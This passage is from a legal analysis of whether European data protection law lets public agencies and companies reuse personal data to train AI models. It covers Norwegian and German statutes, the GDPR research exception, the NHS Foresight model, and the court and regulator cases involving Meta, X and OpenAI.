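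The project also showed that testing whether the model treats some groups unfairly might require information the model does not use. If the model ignores country of birth, for instance, NAV must add that information to the test to compare the model's errors for immigrants and others. The authority distinguished such a check from one that relies on data already in the model, and noted that privacy and fairness conflict when the check requires extra processing. A law that permits training but omits this kind of testing could leave an agency unable to check its model properly.

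### An archive system that goes on learning

A second sandbox project reached a similar result for a product that public bodies buy. Simplifai, a Norwegian company, had developed a "digital employee" that helps officials record and archive their email. One report had found that more than a quarter of important information in the public administration is lost through poor archiving. Simplifai worked with the data protection authority on whether public bodies could lawfully use the system, and the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE) joined them to examine how an agency should buy such a system.

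The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Simplifai and NVE* concludes that public bodies have a legal basis for using the system as decision support. Unless the personal data are anonymous, it is less certain that this basis also covers continual learning, in which the system keeps training on the emails it handles.

With NAV's model, development came before use, so a lawyer could assess them separately. A system that learns continually does both with the same email. When an official files a landowner's emailed complaint about a new power line, the law allows the system to suggest where to archive it. The system may then adjust its weights in response to the official's correction, which the law may not allow. An agency could avoid the problem by turning the learning off or by anonymising the emails first, though free text is hard to anonymise.

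With continual learning, the landowner's email could also improve a product for other public bodies or private firms if the vendor sells one shared model to many customers. NVE's duty to keep an archive justifies filing the email, but it does not obviously justify using the email to improve someone else's software. The project recommended new archive legislation to regulate machine learning in this field.

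### How much the sandbox reports settle

Neither report is a binding decision or a prior approval, and participants may ignore the authority's advice. NAV could have gone ahead with development if it believed its existing powers were sufficient, though it would have known that its regulator had doubts. Simplifai's customers cannot treat the favourable conclusion on use as approval. In both cases the authority reported uncertainty about whether development was lawful, but did not find that it was unlawful.

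The doubt has nevertheless spread well beyond the two projects. *Fra visjon til virkelighet* (Alstadsæter, Ulloa and Aanestad, 2025) describes two 2024 workshops with NAV, the tax administration, health agencies, the police and the data protection authority. The authority's staff said that a recurring issue in the sandbox was whether a legal power to use data also covers training AI models or whether agencies need an explicit power. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, said that it had no legal basis for using the police's own data to develop AI.

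Kripos also showed how slowly such gaps can close. The legal framework for using the passport register to investigate serious crime had existed since 2013, but the police could not begin automated searches of the register to identify sexually abused children until 2023. That delay concerned the use of a system, not training, but it suggests that passing a law may not solve the problem quickly.

Alstadsæter and colleagues draw two lessons that are somewhat in tension. They want the government to provide clear legal powers for using data and testing AI. They also think that lawyers in public bodies reject projects too readily, and that agencies should explore what the law already allows and consider what is lost when data goes unused. Their group included researchers who work with these agencies on data analysis, so their sympathy for the agencies is unsurprising. The second lesson seems sound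 for a project like NAV's, where the law is uncertain and the purpose is close to the agency's work. It would be risky for an agency planning a general-purpose model, which would need a much broader reading of its existing powers.

### Norway's housing benefit law

Norway's parliament has since voted for a power of this kind for one benefit. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 71 (2025–2026)* (2026), its first-reading decision of 5 June 2026, amends the law on housing benefit, which the State Housing Bank administers with the municipalities. A new section 8 e lets the bank process personal data when necessary to test, operate and develop its IT systems, but only if anonymous or fictitious data would make the purpose impossible or disproportionately difficult to achieve. The government decides when the changes take effect.

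The section covers data that the bank obtains under the housing benefit law, including health data and other special categories. The bank can obtain a lot of data, because the amended law also lets it and the municipalities require other authorities, lenders and landlords to supply the information needed to check a claim, despite any duty of confidentiality. Parliament addressed the problem that arose in *Bara* by expressly stating that the GDPR's duty to inform people applies to data obtained this way.

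NAV would have been in a much stronger position with such a law. A model that predicts which housing benefit claims contain mistakes would be one of the bank's IT systems, and section 8 e describes the development of such systems. The bank would still have to explain why invented claims would not work. It probably could, since a predictive model has to learn which mistakes real applicants make.

However, the section does not mention machine learning. A cautious lawyer might say that "develop" refers to ordinary programming, and that the data protection authority had asked for something more explicit. The better reading is probably that a model is an IT system like any other, and that training is how engineers develop it. The ministry could remove the doubt by issuing regulations, because the section allows it to regulate testing, operation and development.

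It is harder to say whether the section covers a general-purpose model. A model the bank trained for its own caseworkers would literally be one of the bank's IT systems, and the section does not require a system to have a single purpose. The obstacle would be the condition about anonymous and fictitious data, since a model can learn general writing skills from published text. The bank might justify fine-tuning an existing model on real claims for a task specific to housing benefit, such as spotting contradictions between a lease and an application.

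The wording does not support a model built for the whole government or for sale, because that would not be the bank's own system. Other agencies could not rely on the section for their records either.

### Germany's rule on automated procedures

Germany has had a comparable rule for tax since 2017, in section 29c of its tax code. The rule is especially important because German tax law defines the original purpose very narrowly. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the purpose depends on the type of tax, the tax year and the taxpayer, so an official who uses someone's 2020 income tax data to work out their VAT for the same year is already processing it for another purpose. On that approach, training is clearly a new purpose, even when the tax office is training a fraud classifier on old returns, and the office would have to find a permission in section 29c.

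Germany has a law that may permit its tax authorities to train AI on data collected for other purposes. Under the wording published in the official law gazette in January 2025 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), tax authorities may process data for a new purpose where this is necessary to develop, check or change their automated procedures. Like the Norwegian law, it allows the use of real data only as a last resort, when the authority needs unaltered data or when making the data anonymous or pseudonymous is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The research service gives the example of a well-known corporate group in the district of a small tax office, where officials would recognise the group's file even with all the names removed.

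Two further conditions are stricter than Norway's. The authority may use the data only to develop, check or change automated procedures, and must delete it within a year of finishing that work. Using health data or other special categories of data also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR or the tax code's own rule on substantial public interest. If a contracted company does the work, everyone there who processes the data must be bound by tax secrecy.

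These conditions suit the testing of conventional software and a small fraud classifier whose weights reveal nothing about any one taxpayer. They do not suit a language model that has memorised parts of taxpayers' letters. If the weights contain personal data, using the model to answer the public's questions means using that data for something other than development, which the section forbids. The duty to delete would apply to the weights as well as the training files, so the authority might have to discard the model a year after finishing it. Section 29c does not address this, but read with the GDPR's definition of personal data, it seems to allow only models that do not retain the returns.

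The section also refers to the automated procedures "of the tax authorities". A chatbot that helps people with their tax returns could qualify. A model that officials in every ministry use to write letters would not be a tax procedure in any ordinary sense, and a commercial product would fit the description even less.

### The German attempt to add AI

In May 2026 the finance ministry drafted a change that would have loosened several of these limits. The draft, which Table.Briefings (2026) published, extended the rule to the tax authorities' AI systems, including their continuing operation. It added that real data are necessary in particular when an AI system would stop working without them. It also removed the sentence restricting the data to development, checking and change, but kept the duty to delete the data within a year.

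heise online's *Tax Office 2.0* reported the ministry's reasons. Training on invented data does not work well, the ministry argued, because an AI system becomes inaccurate without real data structures and contexts. It promised that caseworkers would keep the final decision and that the AI would mainly look for irregularities. The article presents the one-year limit as a safeguard that accompanied the new permission, but the tax code already contained that limit. The draft arguably weakened it. The year runs from the end of the measures for which the authority uses the data, and if those measures include operating an AI system, it might not begin until the authority switches the system off.

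The draft would have largely solved the problem of memorised letters in the authorities' favour by letting them keep running a model that contained personal data. It would also have covered more kinds of model, because it used the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems that generate content. A tax authority's own general-purpose model could therefore have been covered, though the authority would still have had to show that training on tax data was necessary.

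The chamber of German tax advisers supported the use of AI in tax administration in principle, but objected that the changes to tax data and tax secrecy were far too broad and in many places too vague (BStBK, 2026). It wanted the government to take them out of the annual tax bill and revise them with the help of experts. Tax advisers have a professional interest in confidentiality, but recital 41 would lead a court to consider the same complaint.

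The government sent its *Entwurf eines Jahressteuergesetzes 2026* (Bundesregierung, 2026) to the upper house on 14 August. The bill's main set of tax code amendments no longer includes the change to section 29c, but it keeps a smaller change that would add the purposes in that section to the rule on retrieving stored tax data. The rule now lets officials retrieve data for tax proceedings and lawful transfers but does not mention development, so an engineer has a clearer permission to use the returns than to retrieve them. Leersch (2026), in *Entscheidung über Jahressteuergesetz 2026 und Änderung der Abgabenordnung*, announced a Bundestag vote for 12 November on a version amended by the finance committee, so the final text may differ from the government's.

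The episode makes the existing wording somewhat harder to interpret. A tax authority can argue that "automated procedures" always included machine learning and that the ministry only wanted to clarify this, while a taxpayer can argue that the ministry would not have proposed an AI clause if the law already had one. The authority's reading seems right for a classifier that scores returns, which is an automated procedure in any normal sense. It is less convincing for a system that trains continually on live cases, since under the section, development is supposed to end.

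### A law written for a general-purpose model

A parliament that wanted its tax office to train a general-purpose model could pass a law that explicitly permits it. Naming the technology would satisfy the Norwegian authority's request for an explicit basis, but Article 6(3) would still require the law to be proportionate. If the new use were incompatible with the original purpose, the law would also have to be necessary for one of the aims in Article 23. Those aims don't include better public services, but they do include important economic or financial interests of the state, and a government could argue that savings on paperwork qualify.

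Necessity would be the hardest part to defend. The Norwegian and German rules both allow real data only as a last resort, a condition that a general-purpose model would mostly not meet. A law without such a condition would be open to the challenge that parliament had authorised more than was necessary. In Germany, the law would also have to comply with the Federal Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling that the legislature must specify precisely the purpose of data that people are compelled to provide.

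The drafters could make the law easier to defend by listing the records, the permitted users and the tasks, and by forbidding the tax office to release the weights. Each of these limits would also make the model less general. A law precise enough to be legally safe might authorise little more than a language model that assists tax officials with tax matters.

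## The research and statistics exception

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, further processing for scientific research or statistics does not count as incompatible with the purpose of collection, provided that the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. This is the broadest exception in European purpose limitation law. For example, a tax office that has no law permitting it to pre-train a general-purpose model on taxpayers' old letters might still call the training research. The training would probably fail the ordinary compatibility test, but if it is research, that test does not apply.

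The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), published in April as a draft for consultation, confirm that a controller doing research does not have to apply the compatibility test. An EDPB factsheet (2026) adds that this holds even if the controller first collected the data for another purpose. A benefits agency could also pass its claims data to a university or a company for the recipient's own research without either having to assess compatibility.

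The exception covers only the reuse of data for research or statistics, so researchers who later want to use the data for another purpose, such as improving a commercial product, have to apply the ordinary test.

### Duties that remain

The controller still needs a legal basis for the research. Whether it can keep its original basis is disputed. The EDPB takes the middle position that it often can, but must first check that the basis suits the research. Keeping the original basis is easiest if the controller collected the data for a public task or a legitimate interest, and hardest if it relied on consent or a legal obligation. A law that requires an agency to collect tax may not cover research, whereas many universities have a legal mandate to do research.

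Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9, usually explicit consent or an EU or national law on research. Countries may add their own conditions.

Article 89 requires researchers to use anonymous data if they can achieve their purpose that way. Otherwise they should pseudonymise the data, and they may use directly identifying data only if strictly necessary. The EDPB suggests further safeguards, including secure computing environments, ethical review and a guarantee that the results will not affect the people studied. An agency that gave such a guarantee could not later use a model trained on the data to decide which of those people should lose their benefits.

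Researchers may keep personal data longer than other controllers, but they must name at least an area of research in which they expect to use it. The EDPB rejects storage for "generic scientific research purposes". An agency that kept thirty years of claims in case they were useful for a future AI project would therefore break the storage rule, even if it called the project research.

### Model weights as statistics

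The presumption also covers statistics, on the same terms. Recital 162 of the GDPR describes statistical results as aggregate data and excludes using the results or the underlying personal data to support decisions about any particular person.

A controller could argue that a model's weights are aggregate numbers, as an American agency might under computer matching law. The argument is convincing for a small model that forecasts how many people in each region will claim sickness benefit next winter. It fails for a model that scores individual claimants, because each score supports a decision about one person.

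A general-purpose model also fits the description poorly. People use it to produce letters, summaries and advice, not statistical results, and the controller would have to stop officials from asking it about particular cases. Developers therefore have a more promising argument if they rely on research rather than statistics.

### What counts as research

The GDPR does not define scientific research. Recital 159 calls for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB accepts this but insists that the term keep its ordinary meaning, and it lists six factors that indicate genuine research:

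1. a methodical and systematic approach, normally with a hypothesis to test;
2. adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
3. verifiable results, with methods and findings open to criticism;
4. qualified researchers who work autonomously and independently;
5. the aim of contributing to society's general knowledge and wellbeing;
6. the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

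The EDPB presumes that a project with all six is research. If any is missing, the controller has to justify calling it research, which is easier when more of the others are present.

A project run for profit can still count as research. In one of the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial qualifies because qualified scientists follow a reviewed plan and publish what they find. A retailer's analysis of its online customers does not count, because its marketing staff don't share the results and aim only to increase sales.

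The only example about AI involves a start-up and a university that study bias in generative models. They obtain outside funding, submit the project to the university's ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially.

### Whether training a general-purpose model qualifies

That example concerns the evaluation of an existing model. The EDPB does not address the harder question of whether training such a model is research. Manab (2026), a doctoral researcher in Madrid, points this out in a response to the consultation, *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research*, and asks for an example on training.

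Manab doubts that commercial pre-training meets several of the factors. Developers generally aim to make a model as capable as possible, not to test a hypothesis. The company that trains the model usually also sells it, so its researchers are hardly independent of its commercial plans. Most developers also keep their data, weights and methods secret, even if they publish a paper on part of the work.

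These are good objections to the way companies usually train models, but they do not exclude all training. The EDPB allows exploratory research to have a stated objective instead of a hypothesis. Manab also describes large models that scientists built for research, such as Centaur, which they trained on ten million choices from 160 published psychology experiments. The deciding question is whether the team is trying to find something out, and a model with many abilities can be a means of doing that.

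Suppose university linguists train a language model on pseudonymised benefit claims to study how people describe pain. They work in a secure environment, an ethics board reviews the plan, and they publish their methods and results. They have a good case on all six factors, even though the model could also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

Suppose the benefits agency's own engineers train an identical model so that officials across government can draft letters. They might work just as methodically, but they are building a tool that managers have ordered, and any new knowledge is a by-product. The agency could argue that this is research, citing the words "technological development" in recital 159. It would probably lose, because on that reading almost any ambitious software project would be research, and purpose limitation would restrict very little.

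Projects between these two are harder to classify because strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. Manab objects that a company could offset its lack of independence by getting approval from an ethics board, which checks the research plan but not whether commercial interests decided what to study. Manab wants controllers to prove their independence especially rigorously in doubtful cases. The same concern applies to a public body whose minister has already announced the model, since its researchers may feel unable to report that it doesn't work.

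A project's purpose can also change after it starts. Manab illustrates this with OpenAI, without accusing it of breaking the law. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The principles it published in April 2026 contain no such promise. A developer can gradually move from research towards products while keeping the same training data, and the EDPB does not tell it when to reassess whether it is still doing research. The duty to apply the compatibility test to a non-research purpose helps only if someone notices the change.

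### The definition in the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects the definition to matter beyond data protection, because no EU law currently defines research in its binding articles and lawmakers need a definition for planned legislation on copyright and on European research.

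The Commission's November 2025 definition covers any research that can also support innovation, including technological development. The research must add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. It may also have a commercial aim. These conditions resemble three of the EDPB's factors, but the definition itself does not require independent researchers or verifiable results. An AI company could therefore meet the definition more easily than the EDPB's factors.

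The Commission also wanted the GDPR to treat research as compatible whatever the result of the Article 6(4) test. This would change little, since the EDPB already reads the existing presumption that way. A less noticed change would matter more to public bodies, because it would excuse researchers from informing people individually if that were impossible or took disproportionate effort, even if they had collected the data directly from those people. A tax office currently has no such exemption for data it collected directly.

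Governments then revised the proposal in the Council of the EU, and by March 2026 a first compromise had removed several of the most dangerous changes to the GDPR, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still wanted legislators to reject the whole proposal. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE, 2026), which Microsoft convened, asked them to go further, with amendments to settle the remaining uncertainty about "research driven AI development".

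The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) moved closer to the EDPB's approach. Its recitals refer to a systematic method, ethical standards, transparency, verifiability and oversight, and call for researchers to work independently and free from undue pressure. Controllers would have to justify the research label case by case. The draft keeps the presumption of compatibility but ties it to the safeguards in Article 89. Research could also rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, but would not automatically qualify.

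A company could still argue that courts should apply the definition in the articles, not the recitals. But a court that followed these recitals would be unlikely to accept secret commercial pre-training as research.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. A narrower definition could have taken many pseudonymised records out of the GDPR, and researchers would then not have needed the exception to use them. The position is a negotiating mandate, not law, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts that Parliament will settle its own in February 2027.

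Researchers have their own reservations about the definition. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November, welcomes the progress in the Council's mandate but asks legislators to define research by its nature and methods, not by the innovation it might produce. The association wants the definition to cover basic research and the replication of earlier results. Its proposal would also make it harder for an AI developer to qualify for the exception merely by pointing to a useful product.

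### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

Foresight is a generative model that researchers trained on the health records of about 57 million people in England. They built it on Llama 2, a Meta language model, and trained it inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, which leads the country's public health service. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* describes it as an auto-complete for medical histories. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's record from the earlier ones. It is less general than a chatbot, but it has no single purpose, since the next event could be a heart attack, a hospital stay or a new diagnosis.

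The records included data from family doctors (GPs). NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, had begun collecting these data in 2020 under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions, in which the health secretary instructed it to gather and analyse information for purposes related to Covid-19. The collection contains the coded medical history of every patient in England who has not opted out through their GP, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) by medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records.

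Foresight began in 2023 as part of a larger programme on cardiovascular disease and Covid-19 that dated from 2020, and it had no agreement of its own with NHS England. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), ran the programme, and HDR UK's own board approved new projects within it.

HDR UK publicised the model in May 2025. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners then said that their joint IT committee had not known the model was being trained on the Covid-19 data. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. In June NHS England agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer carried out a review.

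NHS England defended the project in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), saying it had a data sharing agreement with the researchers that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed. It said only approved researchers could use the secure environment, and before any results left it, a member of staff checked that they could not be used to identify a patient.

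On 6 July medConfidential set out a complaint for the ICO and the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health data. The complaint is hostile in tone, but it supports its main points with official minutes. According to the minutes, the GPs' advisory group discussed the larger programme in June 2020 and July 2021, before work on Foresight began. medConfidential found no sign that the group ever considered the model. NHS England's defence may therefore be accurate without answering the doctors' objection, because the agreement the GPs reviewed did not mention training a generative model.

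NHS England also ended HDR UK's power to approve projects itself. NHS England's advisory group on data examined the HDR UK-approved projects that had not yet started and declined to support most of them.

The research presumption gives Foresight a good argument that it meets the ordinary compatibility test. UK law had a similar presumption when the work began, and university researchers were using pseudonymised records in a secure environment to test whether a new method worked. Openness was the weakest factor, because medConfidential could find no academic paper by July 2025.

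But the directions restricted the GP data to Covid-19 purposes, and the presumption does not remove a limit set by another legal instrument. NHS England could argue that a model of people's whole medical histories helps to explain how Covid-19 affects their later health. The publicity made that argument harder by presenting the model as a way to predict illness early and shift healthcare towards prevention, which is a worthwhile aim but not obviously a Covid-19 purpose. The government could instead have widened the directions before the training, much as NHS England was then preparing to open another research platform, OpenSAFELY, to studies unrelated to Covid-19.

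**Consent and opt-outs.** Nobody asked the 57 million patients for consent, but that alone does not make the training unlawful, because research can have another legal basis. Patients can opt out of some uses of their records for research and planning, but NHS England had not applied the national opt-out to this programme because of an exception for the pandemic. medConfidential accepts that exception for Covid-19 work. If Foresight was not Covid-19 work, the exception would not justify ignoring the opt-outs.

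Doctors in England owe their patients a duty of confidence that is separate from data protection law. A use can be compatible under the GDPR and still breach that duty. During the pandemic, emergency notices allowed health bodies to share confidential patient information for Covid-19 purposes, but medConfidential argues that these notices had wound down before the Foresight work.

NHS England removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, and according to medConfidential its position is that researchers were not using personal data. But the ICO's guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. The dates she gave birth remain in her record and are almost certainly unique, so anyone who knows them could find the rest of her medical history. The secure environment makes this unlikely in practice, but it does not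 make the records anonymous.

The project was still suspended in July 2025. The model remained in a locked folder inside the secure environment, and NHS England had refused requests to take it out. According to medConfidential, the researchers had not worked out how to show that the model contained no personal data, which they would need to do before anyone could safely use it elsewhere.

### The UK's 2025 Act

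The UK Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, defining scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not. The House of Lords had voted to require that such research be in the public interest, partly because members feared that AI companies would use the exception, but the House of Commons removed that condition. The Act kept a public interest condition only for public health studies.

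This wording is looser than the EDPB's six factors. A company could more easily argue that pre-training is scientific, since machine learning is a recognised science and the company's engineers run experiments. A court could still ask whether the training itself was research or only applied the results of earlier research.

The Act states that research is a compatible purpose if the controller applies the required safeguards. It also excuses researchers from telling people individually about the new use if that would take disproportionate effort. The safeguards rule out research likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. They also rule out research used to make decisions about particular people, unless it is approved medical research. A benefits agency therefore could not describe a model as research if the model was being built to decide the claims of the people in the training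 data.

The Act also lists purposes that automatically count as compatible whether or not they involve research, including assessing and collecting tax. The UK tax authority could use this to defend training a fraud model on records that another body collected, though it would still need a legal basis. A general-purpose model for the whole government would not qualify.

The new definition would probably have strengthened the case that Foresight was research, but it would not have widened the Covid-19 directions or set aside the doctors' duty of confidence.

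### Training under the European Health Data Space

Unlike the general exception, the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, lists the purposes for which people may reuse electronic health records and requires them to get a permit first. The listed research purposes cover training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems.

Any person or organisation may apply, including a technology company, although some other purposes, such as official statistics and health policy, are reserved for public bodies. The applicant tells a health data access body, a public authority in each country, what it wants to do, which data it needs and how it will protect them. If the body grants a permit, hospitals, public health insurers and other holders must supply the data the permit covers. The records include medical notes, insurance claims and reimbursement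 data.

The research must relate to health or care and aim to benefit people such as patients, health professionals or health administrators. A model like Foresight could plausibly qualify, but using hospital letters to improve a chatbot's general writing could not, because that has no particular connection with healthcare. The regulation also forbids using the data for decisions that harm a person, for setting insurance or loan terms, and for advertising.

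The access body normally provides anonymous data, and pseudonymised data only if the applicant shows that anonymous data would not be enough. Users work in a secure environment, may not try to identify anyone, and can download only non-personal data. A developer that wanted to take its trained model out of that environment would therefore have to show that the weights contained no personal data, a problem that Foresight's researchers had not solved. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, and users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

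Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason. A country may override the opt-out by law for certain public-interest work by public bodies. The EDPB notes that researchers whose legal basis is legitimate interest can also rely on the regulation for the Article 9 exception they need. A company with a permit could then train on health data without asking each patient or waiting for a separate national law.

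Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, such as genetic data, from March 2031. They do not give access to the records of tax offices or ordinary benefits agencies. Reuse of those records would still have to rely on the general research exception or a separate law.

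## European rulings on companies that train models

A company whose training does not count as research can still rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The main European cases about training have concerned such companies, namely Meta and X, which held years of posts from their social networks, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Authorities and courts decided these cases on questions other than purpose limitation: whether the company had a legal basis, whether it could use sensitive data, or which country's authority was in charge.

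### The legitimate interests test

In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, because the national authorities had no common position. The DPC's view matters a great deal because most large American AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The resulting Opinion 28/2024 set out the three-step test a developer must pass to rely on legitimate interests, but did not address compatibility.

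A company that relies on legitimate interest must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly expressed and real, not speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. Most developers will find this step easy. It depends only on whether the company now has a proper reason to use the data, whereas purpose limitation depends on why the company collected the data.

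The second step is necessity. The training must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. Authorities should look closely at how much personal data the developer uses.

Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The EDPB considers the nature of the data, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Their expectations depend partly on whether the data were public, what relationship they had with the company, which privacy settings it offered and whether they knew their data were online.

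Most of the factors in the Article 6(4) compatibility test reappear in some form in the balancing test, but the link between the old purpose and the new one is not a separate factor. A social network can therefore pass the balancing test even if training a chatbot has little to do with showing people their friends' posts. The weak link counts against the company only indirectly, because it makes people less likely to expect the training.

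If the balance seems to go against the developer, the developer can add measures that reduce the impact. The EDPB warns that measures the GDPR already requires do not count.

### The Irish authority, Meta and X

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train a large language model on the data of its adult users in Europe. It announced the plan to users in June, with training to begin on June 26. The DPC and others objected, and Meta postponed the start.

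Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that during a pause of almost a year, Meta wrote clearer notices, made it easier to object, removed identifying details from the training data and filtered the model's output. The DPC then made further recommendations but did not prohibit the training. It told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards were working.

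The DPC acted more forcefully against X. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. The proceedings ended in September after X agreed to stop this processing permanently. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against AI before.

The DPC achieved a good deal in both cases, but neither produced a ruling on purpose limitation. The DPC did not prohibit Meta's training, which is different from finding it lawful. Because X reached an agreement, the High Court did not have to decide whether training Grok was compatible with running a social network. A developer that wants to reuse old posts can learn from these cases which safeguards the DPC is likely to ask for, but not how it would apply Article 6(4).

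### The Cologne court and Meta's legitimate interest

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would begin training AI models on 27 May, using adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, including comments, reviews and profile pictures, as well as people's conversations with its AI. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against the use of the public posts, and the court refused. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges examined the case only summarily, and Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

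Meta passed the first step by describing an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help people plan a holiday and draft texts, all adapted to regional customs. On necessity, the association argued that Meta could use anonymous or synthetic data, or only the conversations with its AI. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It also declined to set requirements that no developer could meet, because developers could then never rely on legitimate interests for training.

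Several facts helped Meta in the balancing test. The posts were already public, and search engines could find them. Meta removed some identifying details before training. Users had about six weeks to object or to make their posts private, and the court thought anyone still unsure could object.

The court's finding on users' expectations was less favourable to Meta. It held that users should have expected AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Training also went far beyond the general product improvement that users might have expected. At the hearing, Hamburg's data protection commissioner distinguished AI that improves an existing service from a stand-alone model that anyone can use.

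Yet the court also allowed training on the older posts, mainly because their authors could object. It allowed training on posts about third parties, who could not object unless the account holder acted for them, because it considered the intrusion fairly small with Meta's safeguards in place. Under the compatibility test, the fact that users had not expected this use would probably have counted for more, since the link between a social network and a general-purpose model is also weak.

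The court said little about compatibility itself. It observed that Meta had not relied on Article 6(4), which in the court's view does not provide a legal basis anyway. This supports the stricter reading, under which a controller needs both a compatible purpose and a legal basis. The court mentioned purpose limitation among a developer's other duties, but noted that the association had not concentrated on them. It added that a company could often still comply with these duties when operating the model.

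That remark makes more sense for accuracy, where a developer can correct a chatbot's answers later, than for purpose limitation. If training is incompatible with the reason a company collected the data, the company breaks the rule as soon as it copies the posts. The association might have had a stronger case with this argument, though Meta could have answered that notice and a right to object were also safeguards under Article 6(4).

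The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services unless the user consents. The court held that Meta was not combining data in this sense, because it put fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one training set without linking those that belonged to the same person. American computer matching law draws a similar line between pooling records and linking them. The judges acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, on the ground that a company gains much of the benefit of combining data just by having more of it.

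### Sensitive data in the Cologne case

The court was certain that Meta's training set contained special categories of data, because a post counts as health data if a reader can infer something about a person's health from it. One exception in Article 9 covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. The court applied it to what users had posted publicly about themselves, but not to what they had posted about others. If a woman posts publicly about her own depression and mentions a colleague's illness, the exception covers only the information about her.

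For people whose sensitive data someone else had posted, the Cologne court relied on a 2019 CJEU ruling on search engines. That ruling applied the ban on processing sensitive data to a search engine only after someone had asked it to act and it had examined the request. The court held that a developer that isn't looking for sensitive data is in a similar position, so these people would first have to ask Meta to remove the information. It argued that a literal reading of Article 9 of the GDPR would make it impossible to train generative AI on very large datasets, and that lawmakers who wanted the EU to lead in AI could not have intended this.

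This reasoning is fragile because the CJEU has held elsewhere that Article 9 applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive data. A search engine can also stop showing a result, whereas Meta cannot easily remove one post from a model's weights. The court was aware of both problems and said that the full proceedings would have to consider whether to refer the question to the CJEU, which it could not do in an urgent case.

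heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the judgment is final, although the parties can still bring separate main proceedings. It remains a useful precedent for companies on legitimate interests, but a weak one on sensitive data.

### OpenAI's fine in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than the DPC. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports about a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It conditionally suspended the ban in April. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced a way to opt out of training and added an age check.

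In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Its main finding on training was that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before starting. The other findings concerned transparency, children's access, an earlier order for a publicity campaign, and the failure to report the March 2023 data breach; none concerned purpose limitation.

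The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceedings and nine months before it imposed the fine.

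The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which an authority must transfer any case that is still pending when a company sets up its main establishment in another EU country. A rule that depended on how long each violation lasted would also force judges to examine the merits before they knew which authority was competent.

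The court did not consider OpenAI's other arguments, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the finding about the legal basis. Before the court published its reasons, a Cross-Border Data Forum commentator wondered whether the judge had found the fine disproportionate or doubted the violations, but the judge had done neither. The commentator thought the violations hard to dispute and described the fine as Europe's only final enforcement decision on the period when generative AI was launched. If that is right, the annulment leaves very little case law on how companies first trained these models.

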